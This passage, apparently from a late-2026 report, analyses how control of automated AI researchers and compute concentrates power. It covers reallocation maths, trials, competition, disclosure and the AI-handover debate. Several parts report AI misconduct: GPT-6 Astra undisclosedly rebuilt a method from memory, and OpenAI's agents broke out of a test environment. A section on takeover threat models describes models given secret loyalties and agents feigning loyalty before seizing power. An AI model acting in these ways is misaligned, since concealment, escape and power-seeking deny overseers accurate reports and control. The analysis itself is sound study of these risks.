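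Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, which it didn't disclose. Its version still didn't match the original, so the agents had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

Different comparisons may explain why this result seems to conflict with TasteVal, where the best model beat human experts at designing experiments. The experts in TasteVal worked on the same problems as the models with the same budget, whereas InnovationEval compared agents with a published success. Many human projects fail before one produces a paper worth choosing as a benchmark, so most human researchers given the same assignment might have failed too. InnovationEval also covers only one technique, and the models it tested already have successors. It is still good evidence that in mid-2026 a company couldn't count on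 its agents to produce an important new method on request.

Outside AI research, the premise about effort is mostly false so far. Mathematics may be an exception, as the Navier–Stokes proof suggests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that even in desk-based research, the best models scored 65% on a set of Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Fields that need physical experiments have few automated laboratories.

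### How few organisations hold automated researchers

Compute is probably the best available measure of who holds automated researchers, since agents need chips to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of it. Google alone owned about a quarter of the total, but much of that served cloud customers and products such as recommendation systems.

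These shares include the computing power that companies use to serve customers, who choose their own tasks. If the five companies had 45% of the world's AI computing power and used half of that for research (both figures are made up), their executives would direct about 22% of the world's total.

The leading companies' share of compute is probably rising. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI together had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. The growth has continued. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

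Many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading AI companies more in compute than in quality. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI considered open-weight models such as DeepSeek's "not too far behind in quality". A university or smaller company can therefore run capable automated researchers of its own, but far fewer than a leading AI company can.

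A company's share of the total research effort affects its executive's power to hold a technology back more than her power to speed it up. She can start a large programme whatever others are doing. But suppose her company supplies 30% of the effort behind a technology that would take ten years. If the company stops and nobody else changes their plans, the technology takes about 14 years, assuming progress is proportional to effort. If the company had supplied 80% of the effort, it would take 50 years. Others would probably step in if the technology were valuable and they had the means, so 50 years is an upper estimate. Even so, with an 80% share she could delay the technology more than any frontier AI company could have delayed AI as a whole in 2025.

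### Moving researchers between fields

A company can reassign agents much faster than it can reassign people. A chemist who moves into software needs years of training, while one general-purpose model can work in both fields on the same day. OpenAI moved agents from other mathematical problems to Navier–Stokes within days. When it restricted work on its Astra model, most of the freed compute was running experiments on other models within a week.

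Both of these moves were between kinds of work that need only computers. The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, illustrates what a move into physical science involves. Its robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the results with X-rays, and an AI agent interprets the measurements and proposes the next experiments. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the laboratory runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people set the research direction and decide what to test next.

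The equipment took years to develop. Early on, the staff had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed. An executive who moved 10,000 agents from software to materials science could have thousands of proposals by the next morning, but each would have to wait for a furnace. If she then became interested in vaccines, she could reassign the agents, but the furnaces would be of no use for that research.

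Automated researchers can be moved from one field to another, but the other things a field needs, such as laboratories and data, often can't be moved with them. Whoever owns those resources also has a say in the agenda, and for much of American science the owner is the government or a university.

### From effort to arrival dates

Greenblatt's formula can also show how much difference an executive makes by moving effort between technologies. Suppose an organisation is developing a drug and a battery, each of which would take two years if the whole organisation worked on it. The drug gets 20% of the labour and 20% of the compute, and the battery gets the rest.

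The drug then advances at 0.2 of the organisation's full speed and takes 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 years. The battery takes 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5 years. If the executive swaps both labour and compute between the two projects, the drug takes 2.5 years and the battery takes 10.

Now suppose she swaps only the labour, so that the drug has 80% of the agents but 20% of the compute. The drug advances at 0.8^0.55 × 0.2^0.45, or about 0.43, and takes about 4.7 years. The battery advances at about 0.37 and takes about 5.4 years. The drug still arrives first, but by eight months instead of seven and a half years.

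Finally, suppose the drug also needs three years of trials that nobody can shorten.

| What the executive does | Drug arrives after | Battery arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original plan, no trials | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| Swaps labour and compute, no trials | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| Swaps labour only, no trials | 4.7 years | 5.4 years |
| Swaps labour only, drug needs trials | 7.7 years | 5.4 years |
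| Swaps labour and compute, drug needs trials | 5.5 years | 10 years |

With the trials, moving labour alone no longer changes the order. Moving compute as well still does.

Giving a technology different shares of labour and compute also reduces total progress. When the shares match, the two technologies' speeds add up to 1. After the labour-only swap, they add up to 0.80, so the organisation loses a fifth of its progress. The loss would be greater if agents and compute were poor substitutes for each other. In the extreme case, the scarcer input would set the speed, and both technologies would advance at 0.2 and take ten years. An executive who directs the agents but not the compute may therefore have much less influence than her title suggests.

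In the table, resources stay assigned to a technology even after it is finished, which exaggerates the effect of priorities on arrival times. If the organisation moved everything to the drug once the battery was ready, the drug would take four years under the original plan instead of ten (leaving out the trials). Reversing the priorities would bring the drug after 2.5 years and the battery after four. Choosing the order would then move each arrival by only 18 months. That may matter if one technology protects people against the other, but it is far from lasting control.

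Greenblatt proposed the exponents for AI software, and they may be wrong for drugs or batteries. Those fields also depend on inputs that the formula leaves out, such as laboratory equipment and patients willing to join a trial.

### Laboratories, trials, factories and approval

Automated laboratories can speed up experiments without speeding up the checking of results. In 2023 researchers at the A-Lab reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper. Sisson writes that people still have to verify and interpret the results. A laboratory that runs 100 times as many experiments can therefore leave its scientists with a long queue of results to check.

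For medicines, human trials usually take longer than choosing a molecule. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however many agents analyse the data. Suppose a drug needs three years of research and seven years of trials and approval (made-up numbers). Making the research ten times as fast would cut the total from ten years to 7.3.

Better research could still help by improving the drugs that enter trials. Around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If agents raised the success rate from one in ten to one in five, a company would need an average of five attempts for each success instead of ten. Executives could then bring treatments to patients earlier even if they couldn't shorten any single trial.

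Covid-19 vaccines show that money can shorten these delays but not eliminate them. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, which decades of earlier research had made possible. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, in December. That was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, partly because governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Public officials and manufacturers were mostly responsible for speeding up the stages after design, and a company that controlled only the research couldn't have done it alone.

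Regulators can also affect the order. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review a standard application for a new drug in ten months and a priority application in six. If two drugs were ready at about the same time, the one with priority review could reach patients first, whatever order the companies had planned.

AI research faces fewer delays of this kind. A company can use a better training method on the day it confirms that the method works, and it can copy the resulting model without a factory, but it does need chips. Epoch AI expects that as the leading companies come to use most of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend more on how fast the industry can make chips. If total spending on chips and data centres were about $1 trillion in 2027, quadrupling compute every year would require spending to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only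 if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

People disagree about how much a shortage of chips would slow AI. Some expect AI systems to make several years of progress in one by finding better algorithms, which would make the systems better at finding algorithms. Others expect the need for chips to run experiments to prevent this, according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The people who direct agents will have more control over the pace of AI if the first group is right, while those who can buy or allocate chips will have more if the second group is.

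### How much choice competition leaves

Many people in the industry argue that executives have little real choice. A company that moved its agents away from improving its models would fall behind, lose customers, and then be unable to pay for the compute its agents run on. On this view, replacing the chief executive would change little, because the next one would face the same pressure.

Anthropic's position is close to this. Tom's Hardware reports that the company would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would just change who leads. Anthropic also wrote, when it published figures on its agents and compute, that it would expect those figures to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development. This suggests that competition affects how the company divides its resources as well as how fast it works.

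An executive's discretion depends on her company's lead. Suppose the company is six months ahead of a rival and moves 20% of its effort to research that doesn't improve its models. If progress is proportional to effort, the company loses 0.2 years of its lead every year, so the rival catches up in two and a half years. With a lead of one month, the rival catches up in five months. If AI doubles both companies' speed, the six-month lead lasts 15 months. Faster research would therefore reduce an executive's discretion unless it also widened her company's lead.

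Competition still leaves several choices open, and the leading companies have chosen differently. OpenAI spent millions of dollars of computing on famous mathematical problems. xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. If competition determined every decision, it would be hard to explain why xAI would supply a rival with that much compute.

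Executives probably have the most freedom when choosing between lines of research that are about equally profitable. They have the least when the safer choice reduces performance. For example, an executive could refuse to use a model design that is hard to monitor, but she would risk a competitor adopting it.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that AI was increasingly building its successors and called on the industry to slow down (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had both signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement in July. Such appeals require little of the people who make them until somebody acts on them, and Tom's Hardware says Anthropic's condition is "obviously not going to happen".

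Companies might want an agreement to slow down even if none of them would slow down alone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if both slowed down.

Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose a company that breaks the agreement races alone for a fraction p of the period, until its rival notices and starts racing too. The cheater then gets 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement if p is below one half. For a two-year agreement, the companies would need to catch cheating within a year. Monitoring would have to be much faster with more companies, or with automated researchers that could make a decisive advance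 in a few months.

An agreement to slow down would also give the participating executives more control than any of them has now. A company that slows down alone risks losing its lead, but the leading companies together could slow the whole frontier. How long the slowdown lasted would depend on the developers they left out. An agreement on pace alone wouldn't settle the order of research, since each company could still decide which projects to keep. If the agreement limited compute, companies would have to drop some experiments, and choosing which ones would matter more than it does when compute is growing fast.

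### Where the argument holds

As of December 2026, the five premises together make a fairly good case about AI research and a weak one about technology generally.

| Premise | Research on AI | Technology generally |
|---|---|---|
| Automated researchers supply most effort | Probably true of labour at Anthropic, and less clear for important new ideas | False in most fields |
| A few organisations hold most of them | Partly true: five companies had under half of AI compute at the end of 2025, but the leaders' share is rising | Partly true of agents, but many organisations own the laboratories |
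| Organisations can move them between fields | Mostly true, often within days | True of agents, but not of most equipment |
| Effort determines when a technology arrives | Largely true if compute moves with the agents | True only in part, because of trials, factories and approval |
| The people in charge have discretion | More over the order of research than over its pace | Limited further by regulators, manufacturers and the owners of laboratories |

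An executive who controls both the agents and the compute at a leading company can probably change the order in which the company develops AI methods, including whether safety work comes before or after a new capability. She can speed up progress at the frontier more easily than slow it, because her rivals will keep working if she stops.

In medicine or energy, the same executive could mostly choose which candidates were ready for testing. That would be substantial power if her agents found the best candidates and nobody else could afford to look for them. But the timing of the technologies' arrival would still depend on hospitals, factories and governments, and she would have to persuade or pay the people who run them.

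## When control of research becomes power over other people

A company that invents a cheaper battery may change millions of lives without having power over anyone, because people can buy the battery, buy a rival's, or keep what they have. But if a company makes the only drug for a spreading disease, and nobody else knows how to make it, its executives have power over patients and governments, because they can set conditions that both have to accept. *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, defines power over people as the ability to get them to do something they wouldn't otherwise do.

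The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people can lack freedom even if nobody interferes with them. Someone with a kind master is still unfree, since the master could turn cruel and nobody could prevent it. By this standard, the executives have power over the patients even while they sell the drug to everyone at cost.

### Three tests of concentration

Control over research is more concentrated when fewer people have to agree to a choice, when people who object can't change it, and when nobody can undo it later.

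The number of people a project needs matters because each of them might refuse. Suppose a harmful project fails if any participant refuses to work on it or reports it, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. If the project needs 1,000 people, the chance that all of them go along is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With 100 people it is 37%, and with five it is 95%. Real colleagues influence one another, and a project can often continue after one refusal, so the true numbers would be less extreme.

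To contest a choice about research, people need to know about it. They also need either someone who is obliged to answer their objection or the means to do the research differently themselves.

Some choices are also much harder to undo than others. An executive can quickly cancel a research programme, but she can't make a published weapon design secret again. Neglect is easier to correct because someone can start the research later, although that doesn't help people harmed in the meantime.

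Small groups make most research decisions, and this is usually harmless. A handful of people can pick the problem for an $18,000 experiment, but anyone else with $18,000 can study something different. The decisions to worry about do badly on all three tests and have large effects on people outside the company.

### Developing what nobody else has

An executive could gain power over people most directly by having her agents develop something that others need or fear and can't get elsewhere. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the extreme case, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to take over a state. The paper assumes AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, and acknowledges that such systems would be far more advanced than those that existed when it was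 written, in April 2025.

Their argument about exclusive access starts with companies sensibly keeping their most dangerous capabilities from the public, and later perhaps from most of their own staff. A chief executive might still demand unmonitored access because it makes her more productive, and a head of state might demand it for national security. As agents replace researchers, fewer employees need the best models for their work. Senior leaders can also direct extra compute to their own projects. Eventually, only a few people might be able to use the strongest systems, or even know how strong they are.

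People who control automated researchers could have them design weapons without involving human workers who might report it. They could also use them to hack into robots and drones that an army already uses, or to help plan a more conventional seizure of power. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

A second part of the argument is that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order, and AI systems that obeyed one person would remove this dependence. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains agents to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management argues successfully that these would hurt productivity. The agents would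 then follow an unethical but legal instruction, such as to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty to the chief executive. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next, until an army or a government was using models secretly loyal to the chief executive.

In the made-up example above, replacing 995 of the 1,000 people with agents that never refuse would raise the chance that nobody stops the harmful project from about 1 in 23,000 to 95%.

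One objection is that several companies and governments will probably have similar systems and can keep one another in check. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous, but still sees a serious risk with several projects. Another objection is that a coup needs physical force. Agents can't hijack autonomous weapons until armies have bought them, and building a secret arsenal takes factories, which AI companies mostly don't have. The military scenarios therefore depend heavily on how quickly armies automate.

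The argument about loyalty also assumes that developers can make agents reliably loyal to somebody. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, and an executive who can't contain her agents during a test has little reason to rely on them in a coup. Forethought answers that she might not know they are unreliable. Agents could appear loyal, help her take power, and then take it for themselves. In that case, the agents would end up in charge instead of her, but the attempt would be no less dangerous for everybody else.

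A coup requires many uncertain steps, but the early ones would give a few people considerable power even if nobody took the later ones. Part of the first step has already happened, since Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones by November 2026. Hacking is the clearest example of what such models might allow. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how frontier AI systems found critical flaws in some of the internet's core infrastructure in October 2026, during an urgent effort to make software safer. Whoever runs the best system for finding flaws learns the weaknesses of other people's computers first and chooses whom to warn.

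### Staying ahead

An executive can also assign her agents to AI research, so that her company stays ahead in everything that depends on AI. Faster research can widen the company's lead in capability even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a competitor follows the same path six months behind. If progress is ten times as fast as it used to be, the competitor's models lag by what used to be five years of progress.

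The leader may also be able to extend its six-month lead. Forethought suggests that the leader could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors, or sabotage them. Governments could have a similar effect with better motives. If they merged AI development into one project to keep the technology from terrorists or rival states, that project might have a lead of many years.

Leads also tend to shrink. Researchers take what they know to new jobs, and rivals who learn that something is possible can set their own agents to work on it, as OpenAI did after hearing a rumour about the Clay Institute's prize problems. Developers of open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the leaders in quality with far less compute. Even if progress became ten times faster, a follower that cut its delay from six months to one would have models less than a year behind, measured at the old pace of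 progress.

Being ahead in research doesn't by itself give anyone power over other people, because a customer who can get nearly the same work from the second-best model can ignore the leader's wishes. The lead matters more where second best isn't good enough, as when a hospital with last year's security software is attacked by this year's hacking system. It also matters more if the leader uses it to keep others out of the field.

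### Leaving protective research undone

Leaving research undone can affect people as much as doing it. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, recounts a well-known complaint that only a tenth of the money for health research goes to diseases responsible for nine tenths of the world's burden of disease. This could happen without anyone wishing poor patients harm, because companies and governments only had to study the diseases of the people who pay them.

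Neglecting a subject gives a company power over other people only if they can't study it themselves. A charity can hire scientists and rent a laboratory to study a neglected disease, but to find out whether a company's chatbot makes people dependent on it, the charity may need conversation records that only the company has. Without such evidence, users don't know what to avoid, and regulators and courts have little basis for acting.

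Industry controlled much of what AI research needs well before AI agents did any of that research. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson calculated that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Ahmed and colleagues worried that academics would have trouble studying the newest systems or building alternatives in the public interest. These figures cover who built the largest models and where new PhDs went to work, so they don't show whether companies changed which questions researchers asked.

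Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), found that papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and had more influence. Companies specialised in methods that need a lot of data and compute, and did less work on AI's social effects and its uses in health. But some of the most prestigious universities also had a narrower range than their size would suggest. Companies may have drawn these universities toward the same topics, or both may have been following the methods that worked best.

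*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure and colleagues, later found gaps in safety research too. They examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study also found little work on several risks to the public, including persuasive or addictive features and mistakes in healthcare and finance. Companies may study these subjects without publishing, and so know more than their papers show, but unpublished research does little to help the public.

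Automated researchers could make this better or worse. Cheap agents let outsiders do studies they couldn't previously afford. But outsiders have to use the models a company sells, on its terms, and they can't analyse records the company won't share, however many agents they have.

### A kind allocator, five similar companies and a public vote

If one person directed all the world's automated researchers, she might sincerely want to do good and put most of them on malaria and clean energy, with nearly everybody's approval. By Pettit's standard she would still have power over everyone who depends on the results, since they would have no protection if she changed her mind or handed the job to somebody worse.

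A person who alone decides what automated researchers work on can also make honest mistakes. If she has a one in five chance of overlooking an important danger, the world has a one in five chance of neglecting it. If five people with separate resources chose independently, each with the same chance of missing it, all five would miss it about one time in 3,000.

Five companies' choices may not be independent. The companies sell to the same customers, hire from the same universities and consult similar AI systems, so they might all neglect the same danger without agreeing to. No one would have a sole allocator's power, and a newcomer with enough compute could still pursue different research. But the public may get no more of the research it needs than it would under a single careless allocator, and replacing one chief executive wouldn't help much. Changing all five agendas would take an outside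 funder, a regulation or an agreement.

Suppose a company lets the public vote on what its agents study but writes the three options itself. Even if millions of people vote, the company still decides what gets proposed and can leave out any research it doesn't want to do.

| Case | Whose agreement is enough | How others can contest the choice | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One well-meaning person directs everything | Hers alone | By persuading her | She can, if she notices her mistake |
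| Five companies choose the same agenda | No single person can decide for all five | By starting a different programme, given enough compute | Several companies together |
| The public votes on a company's options | A majority of voters, but a few people pick the options | By voting for another option on the list | Voters, if the company holds another vote |

The vote would be a real check if people outside the company could add options and see the evidence behind them. Otherwise, it could make the company's agenda harder to contest, because executives could say the public had chosen it.

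### Who ought to decide

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued in *The Republic of Science* that nobody should set an agenda for science as a whole. He compared scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a separate pile of pieces, few will fit together. The helpers do best working in sight of one another, so that whenever one places a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A boss who directed every move would limit the group to what one person could do.

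Polanyi also argued that nobody can know in advance which research will be useful. In January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of any technical uses for Einstein's theory of relativity when asked on a BBC programme. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. The example supports Polanyi less than he suggests, because although free inquiry produced the physics, a centrally directed government project used it to build a weapon.

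His system depends on scientists choosing their own problems, publishing their results and judging one another's work. The first condition isn't met when a company assigns problems to its agents, as OpenAI did in the Navier–Stokes effort. Staff there partly made up for the lack of publication by passing good ideas among the groups of agents, but scientists elsewhere can't build on results that a company keeps secret. Peer review is also weaker if copies of one model review each other's work, because they are likely to miss the same errors.

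Polanyi predicted that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill". The Navier–Stokes proof counts against so strong a claim, although mathematicians had identified that problem long before OpenAI's agents worked on it. His argument is more convincing about finding new problems, where central direction may do the most damage. Polanyi also excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument, so he wasn't claiming that a company should let its staff study whatever they like. His warning will matter more for AI if a few companies' agents come to do the work of universities.

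The philosopher Philip Kitcher starts from the interests of the public. As Keren explains, Kitcher denies that truth alone can be the goal of science, because there are endless truths and which ones matter depends on people's concerns. In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013), Kitcher defends an ideal he calls well-ordered science. Science is well ordered if it pursues the problems that people would endorse in an ideal conversation, where the participants represent every point of view, know the relevant science and take one another's needs seriously.

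*Science's Social Responsibility*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out steps for choosing a research agenda. The participants first revise their preferences as they learn more, and agree on which problems matter and how much. Impartial experts estimate the chances of solving those problems. A disinterested arbitrator then draws up possible agendas, and the participants vote on them. A company that drew up the agendas for its own research would not meet the requirement for a disinterested arbitrator, however many people voted.

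Kitcher offers this imagined conversation as a standard for judging real agendas, partly because he fears that a majority vote would give power to people who know little about the science. Keren objects that nobody is very good at predicting what such imaginary voters would choose. This is a serious problem, since an executive could claim that ideal voters would agree with her. Keren would still use the conversation to spot bad agendas. If an agenda neglects something that informed people from every background would probably want, there is reason to suspect that something has gone wrong. *Commercialization and the limits of well ordered science* adds that Kitcher takes too little account of how commerce has changed the organisation of science, which makes his ideal harder to apply to AI companies.

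The companies have a good case for choosing their own agendas. Their researchers know better than voters which experiments are feasible. The companies also own the chips, and Keren argues that a right to property includes deciding, within limits, whether to use it for research and what to study. People might invest less in research if strangers could redirect it. Researchers may also have more at stake than anyone else in questions with no practical use, because they spend their lives studying them. And a government that can order research can also forbid it. Polanyi gives the example of the Soviet Union, which did this to genetics for 25 years.

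None of these arguments covers every choice a company might make. Researchers' expertise tells them what is possible, but not what other people would want. Property rights are limited when an owner's use of something endangers others. Freedom of inquiry protects scientists who choose their own problems, so it gives less support to an executive who directs 30,000 agents. Outside scientists can also claim the same freedom when a company controls the models and records they need.

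The case for letting the company decide is therefore strong when other people can ignore the result or do the research differently, and much weaker when a few people could make a choice that nobody else can contest or reverse. On this view, companies would still decide on most battery or mathematics projects, but not on whether to build the world's only system for breaking into military computers.

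### Handing the choice to AI systems

Polanyi wanted the most competent person to decide each step in research. If AI agents become better than people at choosing problems, his argument could support letting the agents choose. In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about the broader question of whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than any human).

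In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that much of the industry expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governments (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said they believe this is inevitable, but don't necessarily think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who didn't want AI to rule humanity but saw no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and thought it better than everyone dying.

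The dispute became personal on 25 November. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their argument resembles the one for self-driving cars: once AI is shown to be better than people at preventing disasters or curing diseases, more people will die if it isn't allowed to decide. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that people should have agency over the future.

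Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, including one about research. In November 2024, Amodei suggested that AI systems would become principal investigators, the scientists who lead laboratories, and would be "ordering humans" and other AI systems around. Principal investigators usually choose what their laboratories study, so people would be handing that choice to AI systems. The remark reads more as a prediction than a recommendation, and Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

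Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it were more efficient (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete whole tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. He also thought that using AI too autonomously to build the next AI systems might need limits.

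Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that the CEO accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The accusation has some merit, since all of these companies sell agents that take over more of people's work. Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that month, so the two men's stated positions are hard to tell apart.

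People disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post didn't address his previous remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but thinks that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligent systems. The lack of a plan probably matters more than one executive's sincerity, because a company without one could hand over control even if its leaders sincerely opposed doing so.

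Amodei distinguishes governance from tasks, but setting a research agenda falls somewhere in between. Designing a cancer drug is a task, while deciding whether a million agents should work on cancer, weapons or better AI is closer to governance, because it affects people who never hired the agents and have no vote in the company. Amodei treats AI research as a special case, but an AI system that chose the agenda for biology could also gain a lot of influence over people's lives.

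The executives mostly argued about whether humans or AI systems should decide, and paid less attention to which humans. If one chief executive chose what every agent studied, humans would be in control in the slogans' sense, but nearly everyone would have as little say as if an AI system had chosen.

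## Disclosing how research capacity is allocated

People can't contest a research agenda they don't know about. The least intrusive check on frontier AI companies is therefore to have them disclose their research allocation, meaning how they divide R&D compute, AI agents and staff among lines of research. Executives would still choose the agenda, but directors, staff, governments and the public could see the choice.

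### What a company could disclose, and to whom

The most basic figure to disclose is how much compute goes to each line of research, such as coding, safety or drug discovery. The number of agents on each project indicates how much labour it gets. Either figure alone could mislead. For example, a project with thousands of agents but few chips for experiments may advance slowly.

A company could also disclose how much compute its agents may use without asking a person, which would help show how much agents now decide what to research. Small budgets can add up. If each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform could spend $100 a day (a made-up figure) on experiments it chose itself, together they could spend more than $1 billion a year, though no single decision would be large enough for a manager to notice. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore count the compute available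 to groups of agents that can coordinate, as well as to each agent alone.

All of these figures are more useful as a series over time. If safety research gets 6% of a company's R&D compute, it matters a lot whether the share was 3% or 12% a year earlier.

The same details needn't go to everyone. The table gives one reasonable division.

| Information | The public | A regulator | An auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
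| Compute by broad category, such as customers, safety and other research | Regular totals | The same totals, with definitions and likely errors | The records behind the totals |
| Compute and agents by line of research | Nothing, or a total for the whole industry | Figures for each company, in confidence | The records behind the figures |
| Compute that agents can spend without approval | One total | Totals by team | Logs of what agents started |
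| Single experiments | Short descriptions of a random sample | Details during an investigation | A larger random sample |

### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Anthropic published its own figures on 17 September 2026, along with measures of automation and oversight. Safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research and development took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

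Wheatley quotes the company as saying that it measures compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Chips draw power and cost money, so an auditor can compare a company's records with its bills. The quality of its ideas would be much harder to verify.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's 6% share of compute doesn't directly measure how much work the company puts into it. Suppose a company's safety teams have 20% of its research labour and 6% of its compute. By Greenblatt's formula for software progress, they would advance at about 12% of the speed they could reach with all of the company's research labour and compute. The formula may not fit safety research, but the example suggests why a company should publish the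 shares of labour and compute together.

The 12% is consistent with AI at least collaborating on more than 90% of the company's R&D work. Writing the code for a training run takes little compute and the run itself takes a lot, so agents could do most of the work while using a small share of the chips. Such a figure also depends on whether it counts only the chips that run the agents or also those used for experiments the agents start.

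A week is short enough that if a company starts a large training run, its safety share for that week will fall even if every safety researcher keeps the same number of chips.

Anthropic could probably report in much more detail. To measure automation, it drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level, according to IT之家. Claude studied how people and agents carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the work was. If Anthropic added up the compute used in each category, it would have a fairly complete picture of its research agenda. It might have good reasons not to publish this, but a regulator could learn a lot from it.

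### How definitions change the figure

Suppose a company spends 100 units of R&D compute and labels 6 of them as safety. An outside critic might exclude 2 of the 6 because they mainly improve the product. The company might reply that it should have counted another 5 units spent on making its models more reliable.

| What counts as safety | Units | Share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| The company's original label | 6 | 6% |
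| The label without work that mainly improves the product | 4 | 4% |
| The original label plus work on reliability | 11 | 11% |

The highest figure is nearly three times the lowest, although the research is the same in every row. The figures can differ this much without anyone being dishonest, because the same research can serve more than one purpose. Training models on people's feedback, for instance, began partly as safety research and then helped turn language models into popular products.

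A disclosed percentage also depends on the total that the company divides by. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a disclosure in which 4% of a company's compute goes to research that doesn't make models more capable and 64% goes to research that does. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The same 4% of all compute is about 6% of R&D compute, so a company could truthfully publish either number.

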